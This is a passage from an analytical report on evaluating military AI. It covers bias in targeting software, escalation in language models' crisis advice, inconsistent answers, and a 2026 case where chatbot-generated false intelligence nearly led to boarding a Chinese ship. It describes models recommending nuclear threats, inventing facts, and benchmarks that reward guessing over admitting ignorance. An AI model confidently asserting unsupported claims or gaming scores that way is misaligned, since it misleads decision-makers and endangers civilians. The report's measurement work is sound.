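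Error rates are also hard to measure for small groups. Suppose testers draw 8,000 civilians at random and want to know how the system treats disabled women from a minority that makes up 5 per cent of the population. If half the people are women, 16 per cent are disabled, and these characteristics are unrelated, the sample contains about 32 such women. Even if the system makes no errors on them, its true error rate for the group could plausibly be as high as about 9 per cent. Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. Among 80 combinations of sex, age, ethnicity and disability, about four will look unusual by chance at the usual 5 per cent significance level, even if the system treats them all alike.

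Removing sensitive characteristics from the data does not remove the disparity, because other features serve as proxies for them. One SIPRI example is prepaid phones, which may be a sign of an armed group in one community and normal among civilians in another. Suppose 80 per cent of the group's members use them in both district A and district B, as do 50 per cent of civilians in A and 5 per cent of civilians in B. A rule that flags prepaid phone users would miss 20 per cent of members in both districts, but its false-flag rate would be ten times as high in A, even though it uses no data on district or community. Men who carry rifles to hunt or fire them at a celebration can resemble fighters in the same way.

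Sometimes the proxy is a characteristic such as age or sex. A SIPRI background paper (2024) cites research on the assumption that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets. Proxies can also cause software to miss civilians. Software that treats phone activity as a sign that civilians are present may overlook people without phones, and the commander will then underestimate how many civilians a strike could kill.

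A dataset that is representative at the start of a war may soon be out of date. According to SIPRI, the share of people with disabilities can rise from around 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent in a conflict.

People whom an army wrongly strikes cannot correct its records, and their families may never learn whether software played a part. Auditors can sometimes examine the system instead, for instance by using explanations to look for proxies, but this works only if the explanations are accurate. Some technical experts consulted by SIPRI think nobody can adequately audit military systems that use machine learning. Companies may also keep their training data secret. Some government representatives told SIPRI they would never buy a system without access to that data, but it is unclear how many states share this position.

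Research on military bias has so far produced more legal analysis than measurement. *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (2021), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, noted that evidence of bias was easy to find in civilian AI but that there was less research on military uses. SIPRI's later study draws on literature, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. SIPRI says the participants included people from the International Committee of the Red Cross, Palantir, OpenAI and several governments. The study reports no measured disparity in a fielded system.

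Bruun and Bo (2025) argue in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, a post on the ICRC's blog, that bias is likely to appear in subtler and more complex ways than policy debates suggest. In March 2026, 36 experts discussed gender-related bias in military AI at a roundtable in Geneva, according to DCAF (2026), a centre for security governance.

SIPRI recommends several precautions that do not require an agreed definition of fairness. Developers should use recent data from the area where the system is meant to be used, and states should look for bias when they review new weapons. Analysts should have enough time to check an AI system's recommendation against other sources. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would go further and limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, because judgements about human behaviour are especially prone to bias.

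### What incomplete measurements can find

Incomplete measurements can still expose large disparities. The best-known case is civilian and concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely American defendants are to commit another crime. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that high-risk scores had about the same predictive value for both groups.

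Chouldechova used records of 6,150 defendants in one Florida county to show that both findings were correct. In these records, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If predictive values and miss rates were equal for both groups, her equation would give black defendants a false-positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones. ProPublica's measurement showed who was harmed by the tool's mistakes, which Northpointe's figure did not, but it did not prove that the tool was unfair by every definition.

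Military testers can use the same equation. Suppose independent sources have vetted 400 teachers, nurses and aid workers in each district as civilians, and the system flags 60 of them in A and 4 in B. With the predictive value and miss rate in the table, testers would expect about 20 in A. The equation would give 60 only if 43 per cent of A's population belonged to the armed group. The vetted people are not a random sample of civilians, so this is not an exact error rate, but a gap that large is enough reason to stop using the system in A until somebody has found the cause.

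Some disparities are even simpler to test. SIPRI warns that a system trained without images of people in wheelchairs may fail to detect them. Testers could film 100 volunteers standing and 100 in wheelchairs. If the software detected 97 of the first group and 55 of the second, base rates could not justify the difference. The developers could then add images of people in wheelchairs to the training data and repeat the test.

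### Do language models lean towards escalation?

A language model that recommends policies can also be biased, but testers cannot count its mistakes when experts disagree about the right policy. They can only compare its answers with those of other models, or change part of the question and see whether its answers change.

In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, all now out of date, for bias using 400 scenarios written by specialists. The researchers came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. In one scenario, a country declares a border treaty void and must either accept the border or send troops into the disputed area. The researchers inserted different countries into the scenarios to produce 66,473 questions.

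Three of the models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B) recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time when the only choice was force or no force. No model did so for China, India or Russia. Some scenarios applied only to certain countries, but the pattern was much the same in the scenarios all five shared. The options offered also affected the results. When the researchers added a threat of force as a third option, Gemini mostly chose the threat.

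In their newer benchmark, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. About half the scenarios concern escalation and offer five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force.

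The models recommended a nuclear option in between 8 per cent (ERNIE, from China's Baidu) and 23 per cent (GLM, also Chinese) of escalation answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The rate varied widely with the country receiving the advice, averaging 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. By comparison, adding statements that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible raised no model's rate by more than about 8 percentage points.

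Jensen and colleagues caution against calling the gap between North Korea and the United States a bias, although it looks like one. States have different nuclear doctrines. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has a policy of not using nuclear weapons first, which the models cited in a quarter of the China answers that the researchers read closely. A model that gave every country the same advice would ignore these differences. But the gap may instead come from how the training texts portray each country, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. A panel of experts answering the same questions would give a useful comparison, though not a neutral one, since experts disagree too.

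Testers also cannot simply rank the models from dove to hawk. Gemini chose "no escalation" more often than any other model, in 58 per cent of its answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often and declined to cooperate on arms control 69 per cent of the time. When the researchers reran a sample of questions with "none of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 28 of 72 other answers. Most of the alternatives they proposed were close to one of the original options, with conditions attached.

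A single question also cannot show how a model behaves as a crisis develops. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, with a total of 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Strategic nuclear attacks happened, but rarely.

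Deadlines changed the results. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with one, while Claude's win rate fell from 100 to 33 per cent. A test without time pressure might have missed GPT-5.2's more aggressive play. But Payne's study covered only 21 games, and its models acted as national leaders. An assistant that drafts options for a human staff may give different advice.

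### Different answers to the same question

Bias is hard to measure if a model answers the same question differently each time. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) studied this problem in five models that are now old. Each model had to advise the American president, in its own words, during a simulated crisis with China over Taiwan. The researchers collected 20 answers to the same prompt and compared all 190 possible pairs.

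They scored each pair with BERTScore, which uses a small language model to measure how similar two texts are in meaning. The inconsistency score is the average of 1 − BERTScore over all pairs, so identical answers score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. To interpret this score, they altered other texts in known ways. Swapping in synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in substance.

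All five models showed this level of inconsistency. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, which scored 0.73, one answer advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer, while the other proposed spending $200 million on automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons against Chinese boats. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each word, helped, but even at zero, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning produced noticeably different advice. Hiding the countries' names made little difference to most models' consistency, but the names may still have affected the advice itself. A model can be equally inconsistent about two countries and still recommend more force to one of them.

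The 2026 benchmark found the same problem in newer models, even though they only had to pick from a list. The table shows how often all five runs of an escalation question gave the same answer, and how often some runs chose a nuclear option and others did not.

| Model | All five runs agree | Nuclear in some runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
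| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

A staff officer who asks a model once would not notice that its answers vary between runs. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five on average, five runs will all omit it about a third of the time. Accepting only an answer given by most of five runs would reduce the chance of that recommendation from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent. This makes the advice more consistent, but not necessarily better. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation questions, and it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

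## Defining and measuring hallucinated facts

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September, that the report was false and that AI had helped to produce it. The commander in the village example faces the same danger. Her assistant's summary places a missile unit in the village, and she needs to know whether any of the forty reports mentions one.

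The word "hallucination" covers several different failures, and the error rate a tester measures depends heavily on which of them she counts.

### How a chatbot's answer led to a boarding plan

Other outlets relayed CNN's account in enough detail to reconstruct five steps:

1. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. That intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*.
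2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and distributed it.
4. Commanders treated the report as accurate. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that military planes were in the air.
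5. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and stopped. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

The formatting in step 3 may have done as much harm as the original mistake, although nobody has suggested that it added a false fact. An answer in a chat window clearly comes from a chatbot, but the finished document was of a type "trusted by military officials", according to CNN, as quoted by the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026). Officials did not learn that AI had contributed until they looked into how the analyst had put the document together.

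The retellings differ on step 2. In the CNN text that Report reproduced, the chatbot combined public information with secret intelligence from government holdings. In The Indian Express, the analyst gave the chatbot the combined material. If the chatbot found the material itself, the analyst may never have seen the passages behind the answer, whereas an analyst who had pasted them in could have reread them in a minute or two.

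All of this rests on four unnamed sources. CNN could not learn what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* quotes a former senior official as saying that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff", but that does not identify the model. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* adds that nobody has said which checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the boarding, or whether the analyst knew about the error.

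The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. It did not answer CNN, but a defence official later told other outlets that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and remains committed to "rigorous verification". Infobae's *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia tras artículo de plan militar* (2026) reported a similar statement and noted that Beijing had not commented. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked the inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened.

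### What counts as a hallucination

Suppose the manifest of some ship lists vacuum pumps, which have many civilian uses and some nuclear ones. A chatbot that summarises the intelligence on this ship could go wrong, or appear to, in several ways:

- A **false statement** conflicts with the facts. The summary gives the ship's next port as Karachi, and it is Muscat.
- An **unsupported statement** has no basis in the sources the model received, whether or not it is true. The summary names the ship's captain, and no source does.
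- A **wrong inference** starts from true sources and reaches a false conclusion. The summary reports "centrifuge components" because the manifest lists pumps.
- A **correct guess** has no basis in the sources but happens to be true. The captain really does have that name.

These categories overlap. A wrong inference is also a false statement, and a correct guess is also an unsupported one.

According to CNN, the claim about the Chinese ship was false. The public facts do not show how the chatbot arrived at it. It may have drawn a wrong inference from a real item on the manifest, or invented the nuclear components entirely. The Maritime Executive writes that the chatbot "made up a conclusion", which goes further than CNN's wording, that it "inaccurately identified the material". The senators' letter refers more cautiously to "potential AI-hallucination". The difference matters for preventing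 a repeat, because an analyst can catch a pure invention by searching the sources for the word "nuclear", but has to know what else vacuum pumps are used for to catch a wrong inference.

The measured hallucination rate depends on the definition used, even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose testers compare 100 statements from the assistant's summaries with the reports and later learn which statements are true.

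| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| A report supports the statement | 84 | 6 |
| No report supports the statement | 4 | 6 |

The hallucination rate is 12 per cent if "hallucinated" means false, 10 per cent if it means unsupported, 16 per cent if it means either, and 6 per cent if it means both. The six supported but false statements repeat mistakes in the reports, much as the Minab target list repeated an outdated classification. Someone comparing two language models has good reason to leave these statements out, because the models did not cause the mistakes, but someone deciding whether to board a ship has to include them.

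The unit of counting matters as well. If each summary contains ten statements, and 10 per cent of all statements are unsupported and spread at random, then

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 per cent

of the summaries contain at least one. A vendor could truthfully advertise one error in ten statements while two summaries in three needed correction.

*HalluLens* (Bang and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, instead separates "intrinsic" hallucinations, which conflict with the text the model received, from "extrinsic" ones, which are inconsistent with its training data. A model that repeats an outdated fact from its training data makes a factual error, but under this definition it does not hallucinate. This distinction helps developers find the cause of a mistake, but it is less useful to an analyst, who usually has no access to the training data.

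### Why models invent facts

Language models rarely get a fact wrong if it appears thousands of times in their training data. They are much less reliable on facts that appear once or never and don't follow from a general pattern, such as a private person's birthday or the contents of a particular ship. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a lower limit on the error rate for such facts.

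Suppose the training data contain 10,000 notices, each naming a ship and its cargo, and 2,000 of them state a fact that appears nowhere else in the data. If we remove one notice at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that the remaining notices lack its fact. About 20 per cent of future notices should therefore also contain facts missing from the training data. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

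Now let the model write notices of its own. If it only repeated facts from its training data, those facts would make up 100 per cent of its output but only 80 per cent of real notices. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match real frequencies, therefore has to devote about 20 per cent of its output to facts outside the training data. Nothing in the data separates the true ones from the false ones. Each ship has one real cargo and perhaps hundreds of plausible ones, so nearly all of that 20 per cent will be wrong. In simplified form, the theorem is

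hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear once − miscalibration − small corrections.

The theorem covers a model that produces facts from its parameters alone, after the first stage of training. It does not set the same limit for an assistant that receives the manifest as input, and it does not apply to facts that follow a rule, such as the answers to sums. The formula also allows a model to hallucinate less if further training moves its output away from those frequencies, for example by making "I don't know" a common answer.

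Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues extended the theory in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They compared writing true statements with the easier task of sorting valid statements from errors in an equal mixture of the two. They proved that a model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, again with some corrections. A model that cannot tell a real cargo from a plausible false one when it sees both will also write down false cargoes.

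### Tests that reward guessing

That explains why models tend to invent facts after the first stage of training. Further training could in principle teach them to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most prominent tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of naming the right cargo. Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess earns

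0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 points

on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing pays however small the chance of success. If a wrong answer costs 9 points, the same guess earns

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points,

so it is better to abstain. In general, if an error costs k points, a guess pays only when the chance of being right is above k/(k + 1). For a penalty of 9, that is 90 per cent.

The marking scheme can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both can answer 600 of 1,000 questions with certainty and have a 30 per cent chance of getting each of the other 400 right.

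| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if errors cost 0 | Score if errors cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 720 | 280 | 0 | 720 | −1,800 |
| Answers only when certain | 600 | 0 | 400 | 600 | 600 |

A developer who wants to top a ranking that marks answers only as right or wrong has an incentive to release a model that always answers. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the organisers of the main tests to change their marking and state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. They think another specialised hallucination test would do little while the well-known rankings keep rewarding guesses.

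The proposal works only if the model's confidence is roughly accurate. The Air Force target-recognition program that stayed 90 per cent confident while being right a quarter of the time would have kept answering. Somebody must also choose the penalty, and the right threshold depends on the decision. A threshold of 90 per cent may be too low for an officer about to board a nuclear-armed state's ship, while an analyst choosing which of 500 ships to photograph next would welcome a lead with a 30 per cent chance of being right, provided the model reported that figure.

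### Measuring the rate with fixed questions

The simplest way to measure hallucination is to ask questions with known answers. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) has 4,326 short factual questions, each written to have a single, undisputed answer that does not change over time. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

When OpenAI announced Kalai and colleagues' work, it published SimpleQA results for two of its 2025 models, both now out of date.

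| | o4-mini | GPT-5 thinking mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Not attempted | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempts | 76% | 54% |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher on correct answers alone, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong ones. The last row divides each model's wrong answers by the number of questions it attempted. The newer model's error rate is 49 percentage points lower as a share of all questions and about 22 points lower as a share of attempted questions. Both calculations are legitimate, so a hallucination rate means little unless its denominator is stated.

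Error rates on this test are high partly because its questions were selected from those that earlier models tended to get wrong. Scores on a fixed question set can also rise without any gain in reliability, because once the questions and answers are on the internet, they can end up in the next model's training data. *HalluLens* addresses this by generating new questions for each round of testing. It also includes questions about nonexistent animals, medicines and other things, where the only acceptable response is to decline to answer.

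However, a model's accuracy on short questions is weak evidence of its accuracy in long documents. A model can name a port correctly when asked and still put the wrong port in a summary.

### Checking claim by claim

For longer texts, testers split each document into small claims and check each claim against a reference. Sewon Min and colleagues did this for biographies in *FActScore* (2023), using Wikipedia as the reference. The score is the share of claims that the reference supports.

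The method works on any text, including the news coverage of the ship. In the CNN passage that Report reproduced, one source described the intelligence report as "entirely false" and also said that it "almost started a war". The Indian Express attributes the second remark to "another source". The Indian Express's two sentences contain three claims: a source made the first remark, a source made the second, and these were different people. CNN's text supports the first two claims and contradicts the third. A checker who compared only the quotations would have found nothing wrong, but the change makes one person's judgement look as if two people shared it, so the story seems better corroborated than it is. TechRadar made the same change, and its headline also put "nuclear arms on board", although CNN had reported only components of a weapons programme.

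This kind of score treats all claims as equal. Suppose the analyst's report made 20 claims about the ship, and only the one about nuclear components was wrong. Its error rate would be 5 per cent, the same as if only the ship's length were wrong. Testers can give important claims more weight, but they have to decide beforehand which ones are important. The score also ignores omissions, so a summary that leaves out a report of children near the target can still get a perfect score.

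Because checking by hand is slow, testers often use another language model as the checker, and its own mistakes distort the result. Suppose 2 per cent of claims are really unsupported, and the checker flags 90 per cent of those but also 5 per cent of the supported ones. The measured rate is

0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.7%,

more than three times the true figure. Testers can correct for this if they know the checker's error rates, which means that people must check some of the claims themselves.

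### Looking for disagreement between answers

Both methods need a reference with the right answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, presents a method that works without one. It relies on the fact that a made-up answer often changes when the model is asked the same question again.

The software asks the same question several times, for instance ten, and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "pumps for creating a vacuum" and "vacuum pumps" count as one. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the semantic entropy is

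H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

When all ten answers mean the same, H is 0. Suppose the model is asked ten times what the ship is carrying and answers "machine tools" four times, "centrifuge parts" three times, "pumps" twice and "medical equipment" once. H is then 1.28. The maximum, for ten different answers, is 2.30. Shrivastava and colleagues found a similar spread in models' advice during a simulated crisis. On a question of fact, however, at most one of the incompatible answers can be right.

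Semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes consistently. If the model mistranslates a word on the manifest in the same way every time, all ten answers agree and H is 0. The measure can also raise a false alarm when a question has several correct answers, as when a ship carries both tools and pumps. Farquhar and colleagues say they aim to detect only arbitrary inventions. For the Chinese ship, asking again might have helped if the chatbot had guessed, but not if it drew the same wrong inference every time. Nobody outside the investigation can know which happened.

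### Why a public rate does not carry over to intelligence work

The best published rate for a model cannot be applied to the assistant, because the benchmark's questions differ too much from those analysts ask. SimpleQA leaves out disputed questions and changing facts, which are mostly what an intelligence office deals with. Analysts ask where a unit is this morning, what a ship loaded last week and whether a source is lying.

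A model's overall rate is an average over easy and hard questions, so it changes with the mixture. Suppose a model is wrong about 2 per cent of well-documented facts and 30 per cent of obscure ones. On a public test in which 90 per cent of the questions concern well-documented facts, its error rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%.

In an office where 70 per cent of the questions are obscure, the same model is wrong about 22 per cent of the time.

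Secret facts are an extreme case of obscurity. A commercial model's training data normally doesn't include them, so the model can answer correctly only if someone supplies the documents. The test then measures how well the model uses documents rather than how well it recalls facts. Outside researchers cannot run that test because they lack access to the documents, and an office that runs it will probably keep the score secret.

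When facts are disputed, as in the files that divide panels of military lawyers, testers may have no agreed answer to mark a summary against. They can still check whether the summary mentions that the evidence is ambiguous, though two markers will not always agree on that either.

Timing also matters when facts change quickly. A summary written at noon that gives a ship's position correctly is wrong by evening. Testers need to record what the sources showed when the model wrote the summary and grade it against that record.

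An office can get a usable estimate of its hallucination rate by sampling its own requests, as with the 300 summaries in the discussion of statistical guarantees. Press reports can't replace that sampling. According to The Indian Express, one source told CNN that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but gave no number. Calculating a rate requires counts of both the errors and all AI-assisted reports. A rate from one office might not hold in another, because different parts of the government use different tools and have no single set of standards for verifying their output.

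### Retrieval with citations

Vendors often respond to these worries with retrieval. The software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer that cites the passages. This removes the main condition of Kalai and Vempala's theorem, because the model no longer has to produce the fact from its parameters.

Retrieval reduces errors but does not eliminate them. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put more than 200 legal questions to retrieval-based research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, and found hallucinations in between 17 and 33 per cent of the answers. The tools did better than GPT-4 without retrieval, but were far less reliable than some vendors had advertised. Current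 models probably do better still, but the tools in the study searched court decisions, which, unlike intercepted messages, are public, carefully indexed and mostly honest.

Part of the remaining error comes from the search. Suppose the software finds the right passage for 90 per cent of questions, and the model is wrong 2 per cent of the time with the passage and 40 per cent of the time without it. The overall rate is

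0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%,

and more than two thirds of the mistakes come from the tenth of questions where the search failed. In such a system, a better search would prevent more errors than a better language model.

In both versions of the ship case, the chatbot had real intelligence about the manifest but still misidentified the cargo. It could have cited the manifest, and the citation would have been genuine even though the claim was false. The citation would still have made the mistake easier to find, because a reader could have opened the manifest and looked for the nuclear components.

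In 2024 Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, said that analysts must be able to mark "with absolute certainty where the information comes from", according to The Independent's *US intelligence agencies' embrace of generative AI is at once wary*. By then, thousands of analysts were using Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of unclassified material.

Citations help only to the extent that analysts check them. If summaries contain ten statements each and 10 per cent of all statements are unsupported, about 65 per cent of summaries contain at least one unsupported statement. That share falls to about 10 per cent if analysts open every citation and catch nine out of ten unsupported statements, but only to 40 per cent if they are in a hurry and catch half. Some intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI is pushing analysts to produce and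 share information faster, which makes hurried checking more likely.

A simple rule in ordinary code, like the one for grid references, can guarantee that every quotation in a summary appears word for word in the document it cites, but not that the quotation supports the sentence next to it. Still, if the report had been required to quote the manifest beside "nuclear weapons components", a reader who knew the subject might have noticed the mismatch.

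### Abstention

The other common reply is to let the model decline to answer when it is unsure. The SimpleQA figures make a strong case for this. GPT-5 thinking mini gave 260 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, compared with 750 for o4-mini, and only about 20 fewer correct answers.

The newer model still declined more than half of the questions, and 54 per cent of the answers it gave were wrong. The questions were deliberately hard, so the share of wrong answers would be lower in ordinary use. But on these questions, an analyst who trusted the model whenever it answered would have been misled more often than not. A stricter threshold for answering would remove more errors but also more useful answers.

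Abstaining can also do harm in intelligence work. If a ship really is carrying nuclear components, an assistant that declines to identify the cargo may delay the people who should be looking at it. When a summary leaves out what the assistant could not establish, the reader may not notice the omission and cannot tell whether the reports lacked the information or the assistant was unsure. A sentence such as "the reports do not identify the cargo" avoids this, and a tester can mark it right or wrong like any other statement.

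Neither method can meet the standard in the senators' letter, that "no disseminated intelligence product" should contain AI-generated errors. The standard is reasonable as an instruction to analysts, but by the rule of three, no feasible test could show that a tool meets it. Somebody still has to read the original intelligence behind a report that could send troops aboard a Chinese ship. In the spring of 2026, officials read it when planes were already in the air, but they could have read it before anyone planned a boarding.

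## The argument for explainability as a substitute

Proof and testing do not give the commander a number for some questions, such as whether the truck at the edge of the village is a lawful target. If a junior officer had pointed out the truck, she would have no number either, so she would ask why he thought it was military and judge his answer. Supporters of explainability want people to be able to do the same with software.

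### Incompleteness and uncertainty

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gave the argument its best-known form. The paper defines interpretability, which military documents usually call explainability, as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. The paper argues that people want a system to be safe and free of discrimination as well as accurate, but often cannot measure safety or discrimination completely. If the system can explain its reasoning, people can check whether the reasoning is sound in those respects.

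Doshi-Velez and Kim think explanation is unnecessary when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have studied a problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples include sorting letters by postal code and avoiding aircraft collisions.

"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" argues that the need for explanation comes from incompleteness, meaning that the formal statement of the problem leaves out something important. The paper distinguishes this from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position that combines several sources may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and reason about it formally. The same is true of the radar tracker, whose typical error of 8.9 metres would be halved by four times as many independent readings. By contrast, engineers have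 no formal definition of "lawful target", and a million more labelled photographs would not bring them closer to one.

Incompleteness can take several forms. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode. Developers may also optimise a stand-in for the real goal, as when a medical system aims to lower cholesterol without considering whether patients will follow the treatment. A military supply planner that minimises fuel might send every convoy down the same short road. A quartermaster who saw why the plan used that road would notice the risk of ambush, which nobody had included in the goal.

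### Whether the argument covers accuracy

Doshi-Velez and Kim treat accuracy as quantifiable, so their argument does not show that an explanation can substitute for an error rate. Extending the argument to accuracy requires further reasons, and there are two in military use. People may disagree about what counts as correct, as with Lavender's error rate, and a larger sample would not settle that. The conditions of use may also differ from those of the test, which would make the measured rate off by an unknown amount.

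Often, though, there is a definite right answer that is unknown at the time, such as whether a crate contains missile parts. An explanation can help here by showing what evidence the software relied on. If the planners of the Minab strike had seen that the school's classification rested on information from before the walls around it were built, they would have had good reason to look at a recent photograph. They still would not have known how often Maven's recommendations were wrong.

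### The five premises

To get from "nobody can verify this system" to "explanations make it safe to use", a supporter needs five premises:

1. Some of the properties that people need from the system cannot be fully specified.
2. Nobody can prove or exhaustively test a property without a specification.
3. A person who sees the system's reasons can judge them against the unwritten standard.
4. The reasons shown are the ones that actually produced the output.
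5. The person has the time, knowledge and authority to act on that judgement.

Only experiments can show whether the displayed reasons are real and whether busy people can use them. The other premises, which concern specifications, testing and human judgement, vary in strength.

### What people have failed to write down

The specification gap is good evidence for the first premise. In *Risks to IHL Compliance*, a presentation to military lawyers in Brussels, Kwik (2026) lists the difficulty of translating the law of war into concrete specifications among the main problems for developers. The law's principles are abstract and many of the people involved lack legal expertise, so their specifications may not comply with the law.

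The Pentagon faces a similar problem with language models. In January 2026 Hegseth gave his department 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for buying the models. A critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asked what objectivity means when a model assesses an enemy's intentions or recommends which targets to strike first.

Fairness is different because it has several exact definitions. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that these have made rigorous research possible without interpretability. But the definitions conflict when base rates differ between groups, and no formula can determine which one an army should use. A system may also have a bias that nobody thought to define in advance.

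Kwik, Zurek and van Engers try to narrow the gap in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, which outlines a hypothetical targeting system that combines learning from data with explicit knowledge of the law. Such a system could enforce every rule that engineers manage to write, but someone would still have to supply the judgements the rules refer to, such as how much military advantage destroying a bridge offers. So the premise is true, but engineers can reduce the part of the job that is left unspecified.

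### Testing without a specification

The second premise is true of proof, which requires a written property, and of exhaustive testing, which is impossible even for most properties that have an exact definition. But testers can also ask people to apply the unwritten standard to a random sample of outputs, so explanation is not the only remaining option. Suppose a panel of military lawyers reviews 300 randomly chosen strike recommendations and approves them all. By the rule of three, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the panel would reject fewer than about 1 per cent of recommendations from the same source. The lawyers need the files on each target, but they do not need a formula for "lawful target" or an account of how the software works.

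An explanation can still reveal problems that a sample misses. Suppose a test collection contains 500 tanks, 475 of them on sand, and 500 lorries, 475 of them on tarmac. A classifier that relies only on the ground gets 95 per cent of the images right. In a desert province where every vehicle stands on sand, it flags every vehicle as a tank, so if only 1 in 100 is a tank, 99 per cent of its flags are wrong. An engineer who learned that the score depended on the ground would see this risk after a few images, without any data from the desert. Testers could also find it by scoring the 25 tanks on tarmac separately, since the classifier misses all of them, but they would first have to suspect that the ground mattered.

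The best argument for explanations is probably that they let people apply knowledge that isn't in any dataset, such as the fact that tanks can drive on tarmac.

### What people can judge from reasons

People can often judge the reasons for a single decision by a standard they could not write down. Suppose the software flags a man because he visits a commander's house every week. A lawyer can object that the man who delivers the commander's cooking gas does the same. She does not need a general definition of direct participation in hostilities to see that the reason is weak.

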